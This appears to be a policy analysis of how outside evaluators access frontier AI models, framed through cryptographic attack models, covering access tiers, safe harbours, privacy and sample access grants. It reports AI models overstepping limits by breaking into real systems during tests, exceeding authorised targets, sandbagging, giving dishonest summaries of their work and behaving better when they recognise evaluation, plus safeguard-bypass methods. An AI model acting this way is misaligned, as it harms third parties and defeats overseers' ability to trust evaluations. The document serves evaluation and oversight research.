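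How an evaluator counts refusals can change a score considerably. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 40 percent if refusals count as failures, 57 percent if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70 percent if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes to get an upper bound on dangerous capabilities, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary that quotes its system card. That is sensible for a cautious developer, but a model can then appear to gain capability just by refusing more often. Testing a helpful-only version would show whether the model can answer the questions it refused.

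Providers can also close the evaluator's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The main developers' terms of service prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues say this has led researchers to delay their work or choose less sensitive topics. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the terms of six of the nine providers ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it.

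Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve accounts in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspend.

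HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree to refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms and support researchers sued by third parties. It covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, and the listed commitments don't include keeping accounts open. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept outside security research within their own programmes. Some members of OpenAI's red-team network take part for only five to ten hours a year.

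In a safeguard test, the evaluator may want account bans to stay in place because they are part of the defence. Suppose an attack takes 200 suspicious prompts and the provider bans each account after 20. A real attacker would need ten accounts. An evaluator who is exempt from bans can measure how many prompts the attack takes, while one who isn't can measure how quickly the provider reacts. The provider should say in advance whether the evaluator is exempt.

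### Whether the answers depend on who asks

A cryptographic oracle's answer depends only on the query, the key and perhaps some fresh randomness, so an attacker gets the same answers as an ordinary user would. A language model API may answer a red-teamer differently, because the model may detect that it is being tested or the provider may recognise the tester.

Published rates of evaluation awareness are substantial. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate at about 29 percent of transcripts in the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic measured this by looking in the model's activations for signs that it was considering whether it was being tested. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The researchers used different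 tests, so the two rates don't show that Astra is more prone to evaluation awareness.

Measurements based on what a model writes can also mislead. Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30 percent more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording. The model's reasoning about tests had not changed much.

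If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an evaluation will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and in 2 percent when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 percent of the tests, the evaluator will measure 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 percent. If a newer version recognises 90 percent of them, the evaluator will measure 2.8 percent and may report an improvement, even though the rate in real use is still 10 percent. The evaluator can correct for this only by estimating how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Apollo wants white-box access partly for this purpose.

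The provider may also have a reason to treat testers differently. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected official tests from signals such as steering angle and speed, and the car's emission controls worked properly only during those tests. An AI developer usually wouldn't need to detect a test, because it would already know about it. Since it usually runs the model on its own servers, it could also give the evaluator one version and its customers another. Chauvin and colleagues note a similar risk to their own monitoring, since a provider that recognised the letter "x" could always send back the same stored numbers.

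There is no public evidence that a major developer has cheated an official evaluator in this way. An evaluator could check by buying an ordinary account under another name and sending a random half of the prompts through it. Suppose 5 of 500 prompts produce harmful answers through the official account and 20 of 500 through the ordinary one. If both accounts reached the same system, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 400 tests. The check works only for the public product, since nobody can buy a helpful-only model. The check also breaks many providers' terms, so the evaluator would need a safe harbour that allows undisclosed accounts.

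### Whether the provider can read the tests

The challenger in a security game sees every query, but this doesn't harm the attacker because the challenger follows a fixed program and can't use what it sees to strengthen the cipher during the game. The operator of a model API, however, can read an evaluator's prompts, keep them, and use them to change the model.

A developer can see the questions an evaluator sends to its API, which matters most when a test uses a fixed set of secret questions. If the questions end up in training data, the next version of the model may score better without being more capable. A developer that knows how the score will be calculated can also improve the score and nothing else. Some questions are dangerous in themselves, such as those that government experts write to test knowledge of weapons. Some developers offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues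 doubt that an evaluator could verify that they don't. Because questions sent to a commercial API might be retained, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept a fully private set away from commercial APIs.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict precisely. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. Let P_E and R_E be the same for the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

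P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need activations that the developer regards as a trade secret. The developer may need proof that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed tests, and the easiest proof is a log of the prompts. But the log contains the secret questions.

A neutral intermediary could watch the whole test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control. Cryptographic methods have so far mainly protected the developer, but encrypted hardware can protect both sides, as it did in Trask and colleagues' pilot.

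Hiding the tests from the developer has drawbacks. After one early audit of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can offer most of this help without seeing the tests, by giving evaluators better access and more information. In a safeguard test, the developer also has good reason to read the successful attacks, because it can then block them. The evaluator could hand them over once the test is complete, so that the developer can't patch the system during it.

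### Whether a query can affect anything else

Asking an oracle to encrypt a message affects nothing outside the game. The same was nearly true of early chatbots, which only returned text. But an AI agent can run programs, send messages and use websites, so a badly contained test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The belief that nothing was real seems to have made them more dangerous, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better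 when it thinks it is in a test.

These disclosures have already affected risk ratings and access. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the disclosures had created. In October 2026, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Outside evaluators are unlikely to get more freedom than the developer gives its own staff.

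In response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. That is a large improvement, but how much 0 percent shows depends on the number of trials. A model with a true rate of 3 percent would get through 100 trials without a failure about one time in 20.

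Cutting off an agent's internet access makes a test safer but less informative. An agent that books travel or looks for security flaws normally works on live websites, and if it is given copies instead, they may be unconvincing enough that the model recognises the test. If an evaluator needs live access, the access grant should list the addresses the agent may reach and name someone who can stop it at any time. It should also say who will tell the owner of any system the agent damages. The limits should be built into the network, because an instruction to stay within them relies on the behaviour being tested.

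Side effects also give the developer a stronger reason to monitor the evaluator's work, which makes the privacy problem harder to solve. The developer could monitor the agent's network traffic without reading the prompts. It would still learn something about the test from the traffic, but much less than from a complete log.

### Whether the design is public

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows the whole system except the key. Developers of AI models publish much less about their safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for this secrecy. Describing the safeguards could help people get round them and could also help competitors.

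Security researchers have argued against "security by obscurity" for decades, but their argument only partly applies to AI safeguards. Users of a cipher can replace a leaked key, but a safeguard has no key to replace. If a developer publishes a classifier's exact rules, an attacker can search for a way past it on their own computer, without sending any suspicious prompts. The developer would then have to retrain the classifier.

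Still, secrecy may offer little protection. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, hiding MELON's design would have stopped only about one in five of the attacks that succeeded when the attacker knew it fully.

Secrecy also makes test results hard to interpret. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a provider can change a system prompt, a classifier or the rules for routing requests without changing the model's name. None of the nine providers ties its content policy to a particular version. Even a published description can go out of date quickly. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's system card, has a changelog entry from 11 June 2026 recording that the company had changed how one group of safeguards behaved and updated the description to match. Anyone who had tested the earlier safeguards would have had to repeat the tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log such changes and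 disclose them within a fixed period.

A developer can describe a safeguard's design to evaluators under a confidentiality agreement without publishing it. If one team attacks the system with the description and an equally skilled team attacks it without, the difference in their results shows how much the safeguard depends on secrecy. If that difference is large, a leak would be a serious safety problem, and the developer should know this before one happens.

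### Negligible advantage and tolerated failure

Even if an API met all six assumptions, AI developers would use a much looser standard of success than cryptographers. A secure cipher leaves every efficient attacker with a negligible advantage, and one that leaked even a few percent of its messages would be useless. AI developers release models with measurable failure rates and treat a lower rate as good progress. For example, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's system card gives a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

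Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 independent prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a product that handles 100 million requests a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million prompts without a failure, which would take 35 days at one prompt a second.

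The bound assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 requests with 100 small variations each, and the model treats all the variations alike, the evaluator has tested only 100 requests and the bound is about 3 percent. Evaluation awareness also weakens the result. If the model recognised 29 percent of the tests, only 7,100 prompts count as evidence about real use, and the bound for independent prompts rises to 422 failures per million. That figure also assumes that the unrecognised prompts were otherwise typical.

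The bound also doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose a safeguard fails whenever a prompt contains one particular sequence of three tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so testing 10,000 at random would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds the sequence, perhaps by following small changes in the model's answers, can make the safeguard fail every time and post the sequence online for others to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

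A cryptographic security proof avoids this problem because it also covers adaptive attackers. AES has no such proof. Confidence in it rests on decades of failed attacks, which puts it closer to the position of an AI safeguard. But cryptographers apply a very strict standard to AES, calling any attack faster than trying every key a theoretical break. The best known attack on AES-128 meets that standard because it takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key. A machine that completed a billion billion steps a second would still need 2.7 trillion years to carry it out.

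Cryptographers can be this strict because the length of the key sets a clear target. If a cipher has a 128-bit key, any attack that takes fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps shows that it falls short of its design, even if the attack is still far too slow to put anyone in danger. AI safeguards have no comparable target, so people usually notice a weakness only when someone has a working jailbreak. A developer could set a target by stating, for example, that an expert with ordinary access should need at least 1,000 hours to get a usable answer to any request on a fixed list. An evaluator who got one in 200 hours would have disproved the claim, even if no real attacker had come close. Failed attempts wouldn't prove the claim, but they would be stronger evidence for it if skilled evaluators had spent well over 1,000 hours trying.

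## Access tiers in current rules and agreements

The main schemes for evaluator access list model versions and internal signals in some detail, but they set no query budget and do not specify whether an evaluator may adapt prompts to earlier answers. Two evaluators with the same official level of access can therefore run tests of very different strength.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI sets out what its signatories owe to evaluation teams, whether inside or outside the company. Under Appendix 3.4, teams should have:

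- access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients, logits and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures
- relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and earlier test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most evaluations
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

A period of twenty business days doesn't fix how many queries an evaluator can make. An evaluator who works eight-hour days could send 10,000 prompts in that time at 500 a day, or 576,000 at one a second. Two other parts of the code affect the number in opposite ways, and a developer could cite either one. Appendix 3.2 lists adjusting rate limits as a way to bring out a model's full capabilities, while Appendix 4.3 lists limiting the rate of output as a way to stop people extracting the weights of unreleased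 models.

The code comes closest to an attack model when it requires evaluations to match the ability of relevant misusers to bring out a model's capabilities. For the theft of weights, it describes the attacker as a non-state group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million, major attack infrastructure and no existing access to the company. It has no equivalent description of someone trying to jailbreak a model.

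A developer could fill this gap in one sentence, for example by specifying that the evaluator is a trained biologist with ordinary customer accounts, three months and €10,000. That sentence would settle most of the evaluator's permissions. The biologist could adapt every prompt, would see only what customers see, and could send as many queries as €10,000 would buy.

The code also prohibits developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This addresses the privacy problem in principle, but an evaluator would find it hard to check that the developer complies.

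Developers can do without external evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that officials were still collecting expert views on this in June 2026.

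### The Commission's own right of access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check a developer's compliance when other information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

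A regulation on how to use these powers took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's March draft came close to requiring an access grant. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that each decision to request access had to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions.

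*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) lists what the draft allowed the Commission to request, including the weights, the hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could also order the developer to switch off any logging that might track the evaluation.

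A rule that matches employees' access doesn't go out of date when a developer builds a new tool, but it can't provide a version of the model that the developer never made. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, wanted the regulation to cover versions both with and without safety measures. Developers would find it hard to call this unusual, because their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes internal testing as having two stages, one for capabilities and one for the measures meant to contain them.

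Uuk's case for deeper access relies partly on METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR reported that its setup was not robust to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. This criticism seems fair, but more access might not have been enough. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had all the weights and still misclassified most of the models.

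Uuk also objected that the draft set no duration for evaluations and did not require the Commission to publish its findings. Without publication, outsiders could not tell what access the Commission had used.

### Permissions by purpose and by function

AEF-1, a standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. It also recommends that they receive relevant information such as system prompts, known vulnerabilities and the developer's own results.

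The forum recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. This follows an attack model, because it gives evaluators a power that a real attacker would have. But fine-tuning can also reveal hidden capabilities in models that users can only query, which the recommendation doesn't cover, so it suits safeguard tests better than capability tests.

According to the UK's AISI, an international network of government institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, partly to make their results easier to compare.

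Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, avoid levels altogether and sort access by what a researcher can do:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts, reading the probabilities of tokens, and changing how the software picks them.
- **Fine-tuning:** training the model further, with standard methods or the researcher's own.
- **Inspecting:** reading weights, activations and gradients.
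- **Modifying:** changing weights or activations.
- **Meta:** seeing training data and technical details, or using snapshots from training and "model families".

A model family is a set of models that differ in a systematic way, such as in size or amount of fine-tuning. It is the closest thing in these schemes to a set of related keys, because the evaluator knows how the models differ.

This scheme is also unusually precise about feedback. It distinguishes APIs that return probabilities for tokens the researcher names from those that return them only for the generated tokens or the few most likely ones.

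Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to find out which permissions their work required. They found that basic sampling, preferably after fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations in 2023 but might not be for future models. By May 2026, participants at an event described in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* considered API testing increasingly inadequate, partly because models can recognise tests.

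### Three levels from black-box to white-box

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes the permissions of the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
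| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds sampling settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, logits, custom fine-tuning and direct access to classifiers | Adds details of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or for releases that depend on the evaluation. They also match the levels to the EU code's three standards for "appropriate" access, though this is their own interpretation of the code.

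The levels mainly rank how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see, and they do not follow the order of the cryptanalytic attack models. Most of the permissions comparable to related-key attacks, such as using checkpoints and helpful-only models, are already in AL1. Under this ranking, a helpful-only model counts as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only prompts and answers.

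Under this order, an evaluator with log-probabilities from the deployed system but no variants doesn't fit any level. AL1 is also not necessarily the safest level for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. Log-probabilities, which belong to AL2, might reveal the model's hidden dimension, but that seems much less dangerous to the public.

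AL1 includes the architecture of the filters and the logic behind refusals. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "minimal information", though elsewhere they class both of these items as "substantial". They include them because the EU code expects evaluators to test whether safeguards work.

Most evaluators in early 2026 had less access than AL1 provides, if only because they were given less time. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given external evaluators white-box access to a closed model, or more than 20 business days of access. They still thought developers could provide AL2, since different companies had at various times offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities.

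Hurel and colleagues use the same labels, but besides treating the chain of thought differently, they put the system prompt in AL2 instead of AL1 and logits in AL2 instead of AL3. An agreement that grants "AL2 access" should therefore specify whose definition it uses or, preferably, list the permissions.

The access-level labels are also easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that a group of auditing researchers proposed in January 2026. Those levels grade how rigorous an audit is, from a time-limited check of a system to continuous verification that should withstand deception, rather than what the evaluator receives. A team could have a model's weights for six weeks and still offer limited assurance, for example if the developer changed the model the day after the team left.

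### Where the schemes fall short of an attack model

| Setting | EU code | Bucknall and Trager | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Implied by its call for jailbreak testing | Not specified | Not specified |
| Query budget | None | None | None |
| Feedback | Chain of thought and logits, as appropriate | Three ways of reporting probabilities | Chain of thought in AL1, log-probabilities in AL2, logits in AL3 |
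| Variants | Version with the fewest safety measures | Snapshots, model families, fine-tuning | Mostly in AL1, fine-tuning in AL2 |
| Internals | Activations and gradients, as appropriate | Reading and modifying listed separately | AL3 |

These schemes probably assume that testers can make adaptive queries, since an ordinary API allows them. But secure testing arrangements may rule them out. In the enclave pilot with Google's Gemini, for example, the evaluators supplied their prompts in advance and received only overall scores.

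Stating the total number of queries and the number of rounds in which the evaluator can send them would fill most of the gap. With only one round, the evaluator has to choose every query in advance, while with as many rounds as queries, it can base each query on all the earlier responses. A reader who saw "5,000 queries in ten rounds" in a report would know what the evaluator had been able to try.

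### The cost of granting access

A cryptographer can give an imaginary attacker a decryption oracle just by assuming it exists. An AI developer has to build the equivalent access, supervise it and accept the consequences if something goes wrong. Cryptographers can assume the strongest attacker because extra permissions never weaken an attacker's best attack, but that doesn't settle how much access an evaluator should have, since extra permissions can harm the developer.

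Giving outside researchers unrestricted access to a model can have serious consequences. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without restricting access to the underlying software and weights. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not recall the copies.

Giving access also has less serious drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff have to set it up and oversee it, that longer evaluations can delay a release, and that an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. They think developers can manage most of these problems with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person.

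Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix is the most detailed attempt to match permissions to dangers. It came out of three workshops that RUSI ran in late 2025, and draws on 39 experts in total. For each combination of access and risk, it gives one of three ratings:

- **High:** the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it.
- **Medium:** the access makes the attack meaningfully easier but is not the main route.
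- **Low:** the access contributes little or only indirectly.

The following ratings are the most relevant to evaluators.

| Type of access | Model theft | Safeguard bypass | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Medium | High | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
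| Training data | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

The matrix gives separate ratings for reading a model's internals and changing them, which the term "white-box" combines. An evaluator who only runs probes needs to read activations, while one who fine-tunes or steers the model needs to change its weights or activations. Developers should worry mainly about theft in the first case and tampering in the second.

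(The number of access types varies within the document. The summary counts six and the table of definitions has seven, while the matrix itself has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.)

The matrix gives safeguard bypass through queries a high rating but doesn't measure how much risk a grant of access adds to what already exists, so developers should assess that separately. Anyone with an account can already try to jailbreak a released model, so an evaluator with the same access adds little risk except by leaking an attack that works. The added risk is much greater if the evaluator has access to an unreleased model or a helpful-only version.

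The matrix also does not distinguish between small and large numbers of queries. In the matrix, the main risk of theft through queries is distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers. An evaluator who collects 2,000 answers poses much less of this risk than one who collects 20 million, yet both get "medium". A query budget would reduce the risk and still leave enough queries for most tests.

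Hurel and colleagues also match each risk to specific safeguards, such as credentials that expire automatically, reviews of query patterns and contracts that require evaluators to delete data. They make developers solely responsible for the technical measures, while developers and evaluators share most of the procedural and contractual ones. They say the ratings are indicative and expect them to change with better evidence. Google supported the project, and developers took part in the workshops, so an independent check of the ratings would be useful.

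Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to request only the access they need for a specific test, much as Bucknall and Trager aim for "minimally sufficient" access. This is almost the opposite of Diffie and Hellman's advice to test against the stronger attacker. The two approaches are compatible if developers separate what an evaluator can learn from what the evaluator can take away.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places a level called "de facto white-box" access between grey-box and white-box. An evaluator at that level can do nearly as much as one with a copy of the weights but is much less likely to cause a leak like LLaMA's.

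### What developers have granted

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), unusually broad access for testing safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that the two bodies could use several versions of the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. They also received classifier scores, details of how the safeguards worked, content policies and lists of known vulnerabilities.

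In attack-model terms, the institutes had variants of the safeguard, more feedback than an ordinary user, and much of the knowledge a codebreaker has under Kerckhoffs's principle. Classifier scores belong to AL2, but the institutes did not need log-probabilities or fine-tuning to benefit from them. Calling this access AL1 or AL2 would leave out its most important parts.

Developers can also share a conclusion without sharing the evidence behind it. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings on one model did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance has some value, because a false one would damage OpenAI's reputation. But METR could not see how the internal tests worked, so it could not tell whether they had missed the same things as METR's tests.

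Anthropic and OpenAI later arranged for evaluators to work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope.

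The arrangements differ in what the evaluators can publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Attack models don't cover publication, because someone who breaks a published cipher doesn't usually need the designer's permission to say so. In AI evaluation, the right to publish can matter as much as access. Suppose five evaluators test a model and three find serious flaws. If the developer can block reports, the public may see only the two favourable ones and be misled, even if both are accurate. Redactions can also mislead if they remove the description of the limits on the evaluator's access, so an agreement should protect that description from redaction.

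"Employee-like" access is probably the most powerful arrangement so far, since METR's staff can follow up leads that nobody foresaw when making the agreement. The term is also hard for readers to interpret, because an employee on the safety team may have very different permissions from one in sales, and few outsiders know what either can do. METR could solve this by listing in each report what its staff had queried, seen and changed.

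Developers also give special versions to people who are not evaluating the model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them models with fewer restrictions. Hurel and colleagues note that it covers only cybersecurity, but it shows that vetting can make access to a more permissive model practical.

### Two illustrative access grants

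The two grants below are hypothetical examples. One is for testing whether safeguards prevent misuse, and the other is for an audit that looks for a hidden objective.

| Setting | Misuse-safeguard test | Hidden-objective audit |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 in each of two phases, 6,000 for scoring, and 200 to a helpful-only model | No limit on ordinary prompts; 10,000 texts scored for probability |
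| Adaptivity | Interactive, except for a fixed list sent to the helpful-only model | Interactive, with control over the raw text that the model continues |
| Feedback | Phase 1: what users see. Phase 2: also which component blocked a request | Raw chain of thought and log-probabilities of chosen texts |
| Variants | Helpful-only model | Base model, five checkpoints and up to 20 fine-tuned versions |
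| Internals | None | Activations and steering on the developer's servers, with no copy of the weights |
| Information | Phase 1: public documents. Phase 2: system prompt, classifier design and known weaknesses | Searchable training data and a description of what training rewarded |
| Time | 20 business days, ten for each phase | 40 business days |
| Conditions | Fixed system version; no bans; secure storage of successful prompts | Isolated copies of the model; a 50-megabyte export limit; background checks |

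The safeguard test uses 20 forbidden biology requests that the two sides choose in advance. The evaluator first sends each request to the helpful-only model ten times, using up the 200 queries. If that model can't answer a request usefully, the evaluator reports that request separately, because a refusal from the deployed system would reveal little about the safeguards.

In phase 1, the evaluator has the same knowledge and feedback as an ordinary attacker. In phase 2, the developer explains the safeguards and shows which one blocked each prompt. At the end of each phase, the evaluator submits one final prompt for each request. The developer runs those 40 prompts and the 20 plain requests 100 times each, which accounts for the 6,000 scoring queries. If the phase 2 prompts succeed much more often, secrecy probably provided some of the protection, although the evaluator will also have had ten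 more days of practice.

The evaluator is exempt from account bans, but the developer records when it would have imposed one. The report can then give both the number of prompts an attack took and the number of accounts a real attacker would have needed. The most dangerous result of this test is the list of prompts that work, so the evaluator stores it securely, gives it to the developer on the last day, and leaves it out of the published report. The developer can redact dangerous details but not the success rates or the description of access.

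The hidden-objective audit needs deeper access, because the model may conceal its objective in conversation. The evaluators can write the start of the model's answers, compare checkpoints and search the training data for rewards that might have taught it the wrong goal. They receive the developer's conclusions only after submitting their own, so that they don't look only where the developer looked.

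In their matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of theft and tampering as high when evaluators can read and change a model's internals. The evaluators therefore work on the developer's servers and change only isolated copies of the model, which the developer deletes at the end. The export limit is less than half the 134 megabytes that one large layer took up in the earlier example. The background checks follow the EU code, which recommends them for people who could gain access to unreleased weights.

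Before auditing the real model, the evaluators audit four practice models. They know that two have a planted objective, but not which two. A team that guesses has a one in six chance of picking the right pair, so success would be only modest evidence of skill. Failure would be more informative, because planted objectives may well be easier to find than one that arose naturally. If the team misses both and then finds nothing in the real model, the developer has little reason to be reassured.
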